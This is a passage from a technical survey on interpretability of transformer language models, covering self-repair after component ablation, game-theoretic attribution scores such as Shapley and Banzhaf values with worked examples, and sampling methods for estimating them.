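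Two changes in later layers accounted for the difference. Ablating attention layer 18, for instance, made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. This growth gave the Hydra effect its name. Late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the most likely token, and they lowered it less when the layer promoting that token was ablated. In the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Their relative contributions varied with depth, and after ablations at layer 23 of 32, almost the whole response came from the MLP layers.

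McGrath and colleagues used a toy model to separate erasure from self-repair. Suppose one component writes u and a second component responds. In pure erasure, the second component writes −u when the first is intact and nothing when it is ablated, so the output is 0 both times. In pure self-repair, the second component writes nothing when the first is intact and u when it is ablated, so the output is u both times. Ablating the first component doesn't change the output in either case, but that component contributed to the output only in the self-repair case.

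Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on general text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They defined self-repair as a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit minus the drop in that logit when the head is ablated. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair occurred in several model families and sizes, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

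Part of this self-repair involves no other head or neuron. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size, a step called normalisation (LayerNorm in many models). Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. With S and S′ for the divisor before and after ablation, and no other component responding,

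change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ablation shrinks the divisor so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so the 2% change in scale offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 lost by removing the head.

Rushing and Nanda estimated that, in many layers, rescaling offset an average of about 30% of a head's direct effect. The estimate covers only the 2% of tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect, and they clipped each token's share to between 0 and 100% because the raw ratios were too extreme to average. They present the estimate as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

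Rushing and Nanda also traced some of the erasure to individual neurons. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. They called the loss of the subtraction anti-erasure. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that contributed most to self-repair offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the responsible neurons changed with the prompt. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens they studied. Given this variety, they thought self-repair "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation".

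They were less worried about its consequences for finding circuits. They argued that importance is very unevenly distributed, so a head that loses part of its measured effect will usually still stand out. That holds for L9H9, which falls only from rank 1 to rank 12, but L9H6 falls from rank 2 to rank 142.

### Is compensation already present before the ablation?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute the view that self-repair has no single explanation. They argue that a unit that seems to compensate for an ablated component was already counteracting that component, and that the ablation only removes what it was counteracting. A single ablation cannot distinguish this from a backup that switches on, because it allows only a comparison of before and after, so they weakened the signal gradually.

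They asked four chat models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. The experimenters set the core's activity to a chosen dose, λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has its value on the paired statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. At each dose they measured the contribution E of a later unit, meaning the loss in the margin for the correct answer when they replaced that unit's activity with its value on the paired statement. Between −1 and 1, the results lay close to a straight line:

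E(λ) = own + γλ.

The intercept, "own", is what the unit contributes when the core carries no information about the answer. The slope γ measures how strongly the unit responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

One neuron in the last layer of Mistral-7B has an intercept of −0.393 and a slope of −0.398. According to the fitted line, it lowers the right answer's margin by 0.79 in the intact model, by 0.39 at λ = 0 and by almost nothing at λ = −1. An ablation that happened to set the core to λ = 0 would show 0.40 of self-repair from this neuron, even though the neuron would still be lowering the margin.

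The slope γ approximates the pairwise interaction between the core and the unit, because moving the core from λ = 1 to λ = 0 changes the unit's contribution by −γ. Counterweights are therefore redundant with the core, and relays are synergistic with it. The match is only approximate because the replacement value for the later unit also changes with the dose, whereas a value function would hold it fixed.

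Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. These proportions may not hold for the whole network, because the researchers selected units whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted contributions at 0.5 and −0.5, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

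They then tested the law on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, with L9H6 and L9H9 as the core. The law held for seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach, and all seven were counterweights. The negative name mover L10H7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Among the backup name movers, L11H2 and L10H2 responded most and L10H1 hardly responded. In a different experiment, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated heads jointly and found that the same two backups were the most redundant with the name movers, which supports this result.

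The dose account could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed. Every ablation puts the core at some dose, but the experimenter doesn't usually choose it. Averages give a dose near λ = 0 across a balanced set of prompts, although on one pair the dose was as large as 5.1. An output resampled from the same task gives a dose near 1 or −1, depending on the kind of prompt it came from. As a result, the same counterweight will seem to repair a lot in one run and very little in the next.

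The two papers conflict less on normalisation than it appears from their numbers. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of the response in the units they audited, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%. But Ahmad and colleagues had replaced the core's signal with its opposite, which does not necessarily shrink the residual stream as deletion does, and they say their result does not apply to deletion.

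The evidence for the law comes only from true-or-false answers and one small circuit. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off and no longer follow the line. Even between −1 and 1, a curve through the same three doses predicted the held-out doses better than the line did, although it barely changed the slopes. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that some units could be inactive in the intact model and switch on only after an ablation. Their law would not describe such units, and they have not ruled them out.

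Interactions can follow the same law without sharing a mechanism. Where the curvature of the later layers is roughly constant, the formula δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B implies that an interaction grows in proportion to the displacement, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues observed nearly linear growth in six IOI heads. This growth doesn't identify the computation that produces the interaction. In the IOI heads, the slope tracked the weights that determine where a head attends, with a rank correlation of 0.82, and was unrelated to the weights that determine what it copies. Neurons must produce the interaction in a different way. Rushing and Nanda's list of mechanisms and the dose law can therefore both be correct.

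The law is useful because an analyst could use it to look for compensation before ablating anything. In the four chat models, the alignment between the core's output weights and a later unit's input weights predicted the ranking of slopes by size, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. The alignment did not predict the slopes' signs, so the analyst would still need an intervention to tell counterweights from relays.

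### How much each mechanism contributes

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated the heads that copy the answer in the IOI task and divided the resulting repair into three parts: weaker suppression from heads that normally push the answer down, the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and normalisation. The three parts sum almost exactly to the total repair.

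With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, repair came to 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression contributed 0.32, other heads and MLP layers 0.51, and normalisation 0.14. The suppressing heads had subtracted only 0.41 in the intact model, so little suppression was left to remove. With twenty or more heads ablated, the other heads and MLP layers contributed at least twice as much as weaker suppression. These figures don't show whether those components increased their support or reduced their opposition, because their contribution is a net figure that combines both.

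The amount of repair also depends on the size of the model. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, which share the same training data, at ablations that removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution from each:

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression in the intact model | 1.1 logits | 0.2 logits |
| Repair | 0.55 logits | 0.12 logits |
| Net change in the margin | +0.05 | −0.38 |

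In the smallest model, repair more than made up for the loss, so anyone looking only at the margin would have concluded that the ablated heads did not matter. In the largest model, about three quarters of the loss reached the output.

Larger models are not necessarily easier to study one head at a time. The rankings by removal and by restoration agreed least in the larger GPT-2 models, and those rankings reflect synergy as well as self-repair. A model can compensate less for one group of heads and still have stronger interactions elsewhere, so an analyst needs to rerun the test on each new model.

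## Choosing a score: the Shapley value, its axioms and the alternatives

When components interact, a component's marginal contribution depends on which others are running. A head in GPT-2 small can join any of 2^143 sets of other heads and may add a different amount to each. A score condenses these amounts into one number. The removal effect uses only the set in which all the other components run, the restoration effect uses only the empty set, and the Shapley value averages over every set. These scores can disagree even when all the measurements are exact, so an analyst has to pick the one that fits the claim they want to make.

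### A three-component example

Suppose a behaviour measures 1 when component C and at least one of A and B are running, and 0 otherwise. This game, "C and (A or B)", is a crude model of the IOI circuit. A stands for the name movers, B for their backups, and C for the S-inhibition heads, which send the signal that steers the copying.

Removing only A or only B changes nothing because the other takes over. Removing C destroys the behaviour. The removal effects of A, B and C are therefore 0, 0 and 1. Their restoration effects are all 0, since no component produces the behaviour alone.

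To compute Shapley values, start with everything ablated, switch the components on one at a time, and credit each with the change at its turn. Then average over all the orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Shapley value** | **1/6** | **1/6** | **2/3** |

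For n components, the general formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where S runs over all sets that do not contain i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

With two components there are only two orders, and i comes first in one and last in the other, so its Shapley value is the mean of the restoration effect and the removal effect. For head L9H9 and its bypass, that is the mean of 2.575 and 0.294, or 1.43. With n components, each of these two effects has a weight of only 1/n. In a game among 144 heads, nearly 99% of the weight in a head's Shapley value is therefore on its effects in networks where some of the other heads are running and some are not.

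The Banzhaf value gives every subset of the other components equal weight. A adds 1 to {C} and nothing to ∅, {B} or {B, C}, so its Banzhaf value is 1/4. B also gets 1/4. C adds 1 to three of its four possible subsets and gets 3/4. These values sum to 5/4, which is more than the whole behaviour.

### The four axioms

Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in 1953 and derived it from conditions that a fair division should meet. In a survey, Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, list four:

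- **Efficiency:** the values sum to v(N) − v(∅).
- **Symmetry:** two components that add the same amount to every set containing neither of them get the same value.
- **Null player:** a component that adds nothing to any set gets 0.
- **Additivity:** if one game is the sum of two others, each component's value in it is the sum of its values in those two.

Averaging over orders satisfies all four axioms. Efficiency holds, for example, because the contributions in any single order add up to the change from v(∅) to v(N), so their averages do too.

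To see why no other rule does, consider a game in which the behaviour measures c when every member of a group T is running, and 0 otherwise. Components outside T never add anything, so they get 0. The members of T are interchangeable, so they get equal values, and by efficiency those values sum to c. Each member must therefore get c divided by the size of T. Any game with v(∅) = 0 is a sum of such all-or-nothing games, one for each group, with positive or negative c. Additivity then fixes every value. (If v(∅) is not 0, subtract it from every entry first.)

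The example is a weighted sum of three of these games, with weights +1 for {A, C}, +1 for {B, C} and −1 for {A, B, C}. The last term corrects the double count when all three components are running. A gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, B gets the same, and C gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3.

Efficiency is the only one of the four axioms that distinguishes the Shapley value from its main alternatives. Removal effects, restoration effects and Banzhaf values also satisfy symmetry, null player and additivity. These three axioms therefore do not uniquely determine the Shapley value, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) say in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that they do. If an analyst does not need scores to sum to the total, the axioms give no reason to prefer Shapley values to removal effects.

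The same paper claims that leave-one-out scores, another name for removal effects, cannot be Shapley values except in a degenerate case. This claim is too strong, because the two scores are equal whenever components do not interact.

### What the axioms assume about a network

**Efficiency** lets us report each component's value as a share of the score that the chosen ablation removes, not of the intact model's score. Game theorists usually assume that v(∅) = 0, and some machine-learning papers copy their formula, writing the total as v(N). In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) studied a small network that scored 337 on average in the arcade game Space Invaders. They state that the values sum to 337, so a component with a value of 80 accounts for 23% of the performance. But the same network scored between 129 and 175 when they fed it noise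 or shuffled its weights. If it scores about as much with every component lesioned, the values sum to between 162 and 208, and a value of 80 is 38% to 49% of the total.

Percentages can also mislead an auditor when some components have negative values, as the negative name movers probably would, because the other components' shares then sum to more than 100%. Nor does a share predict the effect of removing a component. C's share is two thirds, but removing C eliminates the whole behaviour.

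**Symmetry** gives two components the same score if ablating either one has the same effect, whichever other components are ablated, even if only one of the two is active in normal use. A and B are symmetric in the example, although the name movers write most of the answer in the intact model and the backups write little. The function v does not capture this difference, so an auditor who wants to know which heads produce the output in normal use has to measure their direct effects.

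The **null player** axiom gives a value of 0 to any component that never changes the score, but other components can also get 0. For example, if v(∅) = 0, v({A}) = −1, v({B}) = 0 and v({A, B}) = 1, then A lowers the score by 1 when it runs alone and raises it by 1 when B is also running. Its Shapley value is therefore 0, even though removing A from the intact network eliminates the whole behaviour. A component may also get a non-zero value only because it disturbs heavily ablated networks.

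**Additivity** is useful when an analyst combines measurements. For example, a head's value for the logit difference is its value for the "Mary" logit minus its value for the "John" logit. The axiom does not apply to non-linear combinations such as probability or accuracy. It also does not mean that adding components' scores predicts the effect of ablating them together. The scores of A and B add up to 1/3, but ablating both removes the behaviour entirely.

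Additivity is also the most disputed axiom. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) quotes a game-theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two". *Feature Importance* (2023) asks why importance should be additive when variables interact. Without additivity, however, the remaining axioms allow very uninformative rules. Kumar and colleagues describe one that gives 0 to null players and divides the total equally among everyone else. In the example, this rule would give A, B and C 1/3 each, so the scores would no longer show that C is special.

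Two results make additivity easier to accept. *Interpretable feature subset selection* (2020) presents Peyton Young's proof that efficiency, symmetry and marginality single out the Shapley value without additivity. Marginality requires a component to get the same value in two games if it makes the same marginal contributions in both. Neyman (1989) showed in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that the axioms need to hold only for games built from the subgames of v, where some components stay ablated throughout. The argument for the Shapley value therefore does not depend on adding up unrelated behaviours.

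### Other weightings and the questions they answer

Removal effects, restoration effects, Banzhaf values and Shapley values can all be derived from component i's average marginal contribution when every other component runs independently with probability q. This average is the restoration effect at q = 0, the Banzhaf value at q = 1/2 and the removal effect at q = 1. Rozemberczki and colleagues cite a 1972 result by Guillermo Owen that averaging over all q from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value.

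In the example, A adds something only if C is running and B is not, so A's score at q is q(1 − q). C adds something unless A and B are both off, so C's score is 1 − (1 − q)². The averages over q are 1/6 and 2/3, as before. At q = 0.9, A and B score 0.09 and C scores 0.99. An analyst who distrusts heavily ablated networks can choose a q near 1, but redundant components then score close to 0, as they do with removal effects.

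Banzhaf and Shapley values differ more in large networks than in this example. With 143 other heads, about 95% of all subsets contain 60 to 83 of them. The Banzhaf value therefore measures a head's effect almost entirely in networks that are about half ablated, whereas the Shapley value gives equal weight to every number of running heads from 0 to 143.

Another option is asymmetric Shapley values, which Kumar and colleagues describe. These give up symmetry and average over only the orders that place causes before their effects. Kumar and colleagues consider the need for causal knowledge a serious limitation, since people often do not know how a model's inputs affect each other. This is less of a problem for the parts of a transformer, because a head in layer 8 can influence one in layer 9 but never the reverse.

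If C is upstream of A and B, as the S-inhibition heads are, only the orders C, A, B and C, B, A remain. A and B get 1/2 each, and C gets 0 because it produces nothing until a copying head is running. Putting downstream components first gives C all the credit. In general, the last component switched on gets all the credit when components depend on each other in series, and the first gets it when they are redundant. Requiring only that A comes before its backup B gives A 1/3, B 0 and C 2/3. An analyst may want this result, but it requires deciding in advance that B is the backup.

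In *MinShap*, Zheng and Raskutti (2026) detect redundancy by scoring each component by the minimum of its marginal contributions instead of the average. This requires null monotonicity, which means that if a component adds nothing to some set, it adds nothing to any larger set. When this condition holds and no contribution is negative, the minimum is 0 exactly when the removal effect is 0.

The OR network satisfies the condition, and MinShap correctly gives both of its components 0. The example violates the condition because A adds nothing to the empty set but adds 1 to {C}. All three minima are 0, so MinShap would classify C as redundant, although the behaviour cannot survive without it. The same thing happens to any component that needs a partner. Zheng and Raskutti suggest that the condition is plausible for sparse autoencoder features and for modular circuits. They warn that strong redundancy,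 non-linear interactions and reconfiguration under ablation may break it. All three are common in trained transformers.

The MinShap experiments test the selection of input variables for statistical models, not components. In four simulated settings with 20 variables, MinShap selected more consistent sets of variables across repetitions than leave-one-out selection did, with an average overlap of 0.78 to 0.98 compared with 0.67 to 0.74. Selection is difficult in those settings partly because removing a variable means fitting a new model to noisy data. For a fixed network and a fixed set of prompts, a removal effect has no such noise, so the analyst can measure it directly if null monotonicity holds.

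| Score | A | B | C | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | 0 | 0 | 1 | What does the intact model lose without this component? |
| Restoration effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | What can this component do alone? |
| Banzhaf value | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | What does it add, on average, if a coin toss decides whether each other component runs? |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | What is its share of the total if all orders count equally? |
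| Upstream components first | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | What does it add once everything it depends on is running? |
| MinShap | 0 | 0 | 0 | Does it add something in every context? |

### From lesioned brains to language models

Neuroscientists encountered the problem of interacting lesions before machine-learning researchers did. *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) concluded that even simple neuronal systems require experiments that disable several elements at once. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which treats the results of such experiments as entries of v, and applied it to a model of the circuit that controls swimming in lampreys and to experiments that temporarily deactivated parts of cats' brains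 by cooling them.

Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, used the method on five yeast genes that help to repair DNA after ultraviolet radiation. They had measured survival for 21 of the 32 possible combinations of intact and deleted genes, and they predicted the rest with a regression model. A simplified formula for the results, in which each gene's name stands for 1 if the gene is intact and 0 if not, is

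survival = RAD18 × (0.26 REV3 + 0.17 RAD24 + 0.12 ELG1 + 0.20 REV3·RAD24 + 0.15 REV3·ELG1 + 0.10 RAD24·ELG1).

Each term is an all-or-nothing game, so we can divide its coefficient equally among its genes. This gives RAD18 about 0.43 and REV3 about 0.25. Like C, RAD18 gets less than half, even though the formula predicts no survival without it.

Fakhar and Hilgetag compared single and multiple lesions in their Space Invaders network, which has 19 neurons. One output neuron stands for "no action". An input neuron excites it, and a self-connection inhibits it. Cutting that self-connection did more damage than any other single cut to a connection, because the output neuron became overactive and the player froze. Removing the whole output neuron did almost no harm, yet it had the highest Shapley value of all the neurons, estimated from 1,000 orders. The connection that excites it had a large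 negative value, although cutting that connection alone had no particular effect.

Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions give biased results, but a single lesion correctly shows that the intact network would lose almost nothing without the "no action" neuron. The neuron's high value comes from networks in which other neurons are also missing. Those networks still helped the researchers find the mechanism by exposing the balance between excitation and inhibition.

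Dixit and colleagues applied the method to much larger models. Scoring Mixtral's 256 experts on nine tasks in three domains, with 1,000 random orders, took just under nine days on one graphics processor. Scores in the first six layers were similar for all nine tasks. In later layers they were similar only for tasks within the same domain, which suggests that experts in later layers are more specialised.

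To check the scores, they removed experts according to their arithmetic scores and tested the model on a separate set of mathematical word problems, of which it normally solved about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts reduced accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-scoring expert. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. The scores therefore carried over to a new task, but the test did not compare Shapley values with removal effects. Ranking experts by removal effects needs only 257 configurations of the model and might have worked as well.

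The study also included small networks that recognise handwritten digits, each with 200 hidden neurons. Removing the 40 highest-scoring neurons reduced accuracy to chance in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, but only to 50% in those trained without it. The penalty had concentrated the work in a few neurons. In a network that generates faces, Dixit and colleagues calculated each filter's value separately for every pixel, then grouped filters whose values formed similar patterns. Removing one group turned brown hair blond. Removing the group responsible for teeth led the network to produce smiles with closed lips, so the faces still looked realistic.

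### Objections and replies

Most criticism of Shapley values concerns the inputs of a model, not its components, so each objection has to be checked against ablation games.

Kumar and colleagues argue that the average includes situations that never arise in practice. If one input is always the product of two others, changing the inputs independently creates impossible combinations, and the model's response to these affects the scores. They cite researchers who exploited this by building models that discriminated on ordinary data but appeared fair because they behaved differently on the artificial inputs used for the explanation. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that some sets should not count at all.

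The objection applies fully to components. With 144 heads, half the weight in a head's Shapley value falls on networks in which at least half of the other heads are ablated, and nobody uses such networks. One reply is that a removal effect also comes from a network nobody uses, so the difference is one of degree. A less disruptive replacement value, such as the optimised constant, reduces the problem, and so does a q near 1. But removing heavily ablated networks from the average also removes much of the evidence about backups, whose effects appear only when several components are missing.

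The Shapley value can also hide backups, although it is known for handling redundancy. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that two interchangeable components, such as those in the OR network, get equal and positive Shapley values instead of zeros. This is an improvement, but the values shrink quickly as the number of backups grows. Suppose a behaviour needs C and any one of k interchangeable components. C then gets k/(k + 1), and each of the others gets 1/(k(k + 1)). With eleven interchangeable components, as many as the name movers and backups in the IOI circuit, each gets 1/132. Together they get 1/12, although ablating all eleven would destroy the behaviour, as ablating C would. An estimate from a small sample of orders could easily miss a value of 1/132.

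Treating the eleven as a single player solves this, giving that player and C 1/2 each, but the analyst has to know the group beforehand. Ranking the members individually may be pointless anyway. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when input features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally good models rely on those features to different degrees. By analogy, retraining a network might change which of two redundant heads is the main one. This matters for claims about an architecture or a training method, but not for claims about one fixed model.

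Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, use toy examples to show that the axioms can work against choosing a good subset of features. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that irrelevant features can get higher exact values than relevant ones, so better estimation would not help. The usual reply is that attribution and selection are different tasks. A follow-up report, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), objects that it is then hard to see what the scores could mean without misleading their users. The distinction between attribution and selection is sound for components, provided that nobody builds a circuit by simply keeping those with the highest values. In the example, keeping the two highest scorers means keeping C and either A or B. That circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, but ablating its one copying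 component in the full model would not stop the behaviour.

A related complaint is that Shapley values have no clear meaning. *Feature Importance* questions what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, and *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) reports the criticism that the values do not correspond to any tangible property. In an ablation game, a value of 0.5 logits does have a definite meaning. If components are switched on in a random order, switching on this one adds 0.5 logits on average. However, auditors rarely want to know that average.

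The most fundamental objection is that a fair division does not identify causes. Kumar and colleagues discuss a beetle that grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has at least one of two mutations. This case has the same structure as "C and (A or B)". They cite the philosopher Peter Lipton, who argued that people prefer temperature as the explanation because neither mutation is necessary. Dividing credit for the long wings among all three factors conflicts with that preference.

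When the players are inputs, some versions of the Shapley value give credit to a variable that the model ignores, only because it is correlated with one that the model uses. This doesn't happen with ablated components, because ablation is an intervention, and a component whose output has no effect on later computation is a null player and gets 0. Every marginal contribution in the average is a causal effect within the chosen experiment. The axioms determine only how to weight these effects, and the causal effects themselves don't determine those weights.

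*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the averaging can hide how a model behaves near the input of interest. The result covers all methods whose scores sum to the change from a baseline and which treat non-interacting features separately. For sufficiently flexible models, no test based only on such scores can guarantee better than random guessing about how the output responds to small changes in a feature. The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input but have the same scores, because differences elsewhere offset the differences near it.

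The theorem assumes features with many possible values, so it does not directly cover components that are either running or ablated. But the same weakness appears in the two-component networks. An AND network, an OR network and an additive network with equal parts all have Shapley values of 1/2 and 1/2, so those values alone cannot be used to tell whether removing one component would lower the output by 1, 0 or 0.5.

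Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that made this mistake by interpreting Shapley values near zero as showing that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the overall result. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly, which often works better than a complex attribution method. The direct way to test whether removing a component would remove a behaviour is to ablate that component, first alone and then together with its likely backups.

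## Estimating Shapley values from a limited number of ablations

Computing exact Shapley values requires v(S) for every set S of running components, and each extra component doubles the number of sets. Ten components need 1,024 evaluations of v, and twenty need about a million. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit would need 67 million, which would take 78 days at ten evaluations a second. In larger games, an analyst has to estimate the values from a sample of ablations or use gradients.

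### Games small enough to solve exactly

*Circuit Fingerprints* keeps its game small by analysing a single attention head, with the query (Q), key (K) and value (V) vectors as the three players. The head compares the query vector from the current position with the key vector from each position so far. These comparisons set the attention weights, which the head uses to mix the value vectors from those positions. A running player comes from the original prompt, and an ablated one comes from a contrasting prompt. The score v measures how far the head's output points towards the right answer and away from the wrong one.

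Three players form only eight sets, so the Shapley value has a short exact formula:

φ_Q = 1/3 [v(Q) − v(∅)] + 1/6 [v(QK) − v(K)] + 1/6 [v(QV) − v(V)] + 1/3 [v(QKV) − v(KV)].

On the IOI task, the query gets the largest share in the name movers, and the key gets the largest share in the S-inhibition heads. The name mover result fits the earlier account of the circuit, in which S-inhibition heads steer where the name movers attend. But the game only measures a head's own output, so it leaves out how later layers respond, including self-repair.

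Grouping components is another way to reduce the number of players. Treating each of the seven groups of heads in the IOI circuit as one player, and the other 118 heads together as an eighth, would require only 256 evaluations, but it would not reveal interactions inside a group.

### Permutation sampling

The standard estimator repeats the calculation from the three-component example, but with a random sample of orders instead of all of them. For each order, the analyst switches the components on one at a time and credits each component with the change in v. A component's estimated Shapley value is the average of its credits.

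For 144 heads, each order takes 143 new evaluations, because v(∅) and v(N) are the same every time.

The estimate is unbiased because a component's Shapley value is its expected credit when every order is equally likely. The estimate's standard error is σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of the component's credit across orders and m is the number of orders sampled. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many orders. The credits in each order sum to v(N) − v(∅), so the estimates for all components have the right total even when individual estimates are wrong.

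In the "C and (A or B)" game, C's credit is 1 in two thirds of the orders and 0 in the rest, so its Shapley value is 0.67 and its credit has a standard deviation of 0.47. An estimate from 100 sampled orders has a standard error of about 0.05. Sampling takes many orders because the components interact. In an additive game, each component's credit is the same in every order, so one order is enough.

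### A budget for 144 heads

Suppose an analyst wants the Shapley values of GPT-2 small's heads to within 0.1 logits, with 95% confidence that all 144 estimates are that accurate. If every marginal contribution lies between −3 and 3, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this when

m ≥ R² ln(2n/α) / (2ε²),

where R = 6 is the width of the range, n = 144, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. The result is about 15,600 orders, or 2.2 million evaluations.

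If we assume that the average credit is roughly normally distributed, we get a much smaller number of orders. For a single head whose credit has a standard deviation of 0.3, a 95% interval of ±0.1 requires (1.96 × 0.3 / 0.1)² ≈ 35 orders, or about 5,000 evaluations.

The two budgets differ by a factor of about 450, mostly because of the spread of the credits. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold in the worst case, where half of the credits are −3 and half are 3. The standard deviation is then 3 instead of 0.3, which multiplies the number of orders by 100. Covering all 144 heads at once multiplies it by another 3.3, and the remaining factor of 1.35 comes from not assuming normality.

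An empirical Bernstein bound lies between these extremes, because it uses both the range and the standard deviation seen in the sample. Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, used a version in which, with probability 1 − δ, the error after t orders is at most

σ √(2 ln(3/δ) / t) + 3R ln(3/δ) / t.

| Method | Covers | Orders | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, range 6 | All 144 heads | 15,600 | 2.2 million |
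| Empirical Bernstein, range 6, standard deviation 0.3 | All 144 heads | 2,200 | 320,000 |
| Normal approximation, standard deviation 0.3 | All 144 heads | 115 | 16,500 |
| Normal approximation, standard deviation 0.3 | One head | 35 | 5,000 |

If each evaluation averages over 100 prompts, even the smallest budget takes half a million forward passes.

The small sample sizes depend on the standard deviation, which an analyst has to estimate from a pilot run. Name mover L9H9 adds 2.575 when restored alone and 0.294 in the intact model, so a standard deviation of 0.3 may be too low for it. A standard deviation of 1 would require about 385 orders for that head.

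Rare contributions can also make the normal approximation unreliable. If a head adds 3 in one order out of 100 and nothing otherwise, its standard deviation is 0.3, but a sample of 35 orders has a 70% chance of including no such case. The analyst would then see an estimate of 0 with no apparent error. Backups contribute rarely in this way. In the earlier example with eleven interchangeable components, each contributes in only one order out of 132, so the analyst would need to sample 394 orders for a 95% chance of seeing a given component contribute at least once.

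### Neuron Shapley: truncation and bandit sampling

In 2020, Ghorbani and Zou estimated Shapley values for a much larger game, whose players were the 17,216 convolutional filters of the image classifier Inception-v3. Ablating every filter one at a time in a single order would take over 17,000 evaluations. They reduced the computation in two ways.

Truncation was one way to reduce the number of ablations. The procedure removed filters from the intact network in random order until accuracy fell below a threshold, then gave every remaining filter a credit of 0 for that order. Removing about 10% of the filters at random was enough to break the network, so truncation avoided about 90% of the ablations.

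The other was bandit sampling. Ghorbani and Zou wanted to identify the top 100 filters, not to measure every value precisely. They kept an empirical Bernstein confidence interval for each filter and stopped sampling a filter once its interval no longer contained the 100th-largest estimate, because it was then clearly inside or outside the top 100.

In SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, bandit sampling needed 8.7% as many samples as plain permutation sampling, and the two sets of values had a rank correlation of 0.988. The reduction in evaluations may be smaller, because a complete order yields one contribution per evaluation, but once few filters remain under study, each contribution takes two evaluations, one before the filter's turn and one after.

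For Inception-v3, the calculation took 21 hours on 100 machines. Removing the 10 highest-scoring filters then reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou also scored how much filters contributed to recognising single classes, such as zebras. For the four classes they present, removing the filters with the highest Shapley values did more damage than removing those with the largest removal effects.

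Truncation adds a bias that more sampling cannot reduce. The estimates sum to v(N) minus the average score at the cut-off, instead of v(N) − v(∅). The bias is small if further ablations barely change the score below the threshold, as is nearly true of an image classifier at chance accuracy. A logit difference has no such floor, so it can keep changing. On the IOI task, for example, ablating the other 118 heads after the 26 circuit heads partly restores the logit difference. Truncation would stop an order that removes the circuit first before this recovery, so the other heads would not receive their negative credits.

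### Shapley Head Pruning: acting only on clear cases

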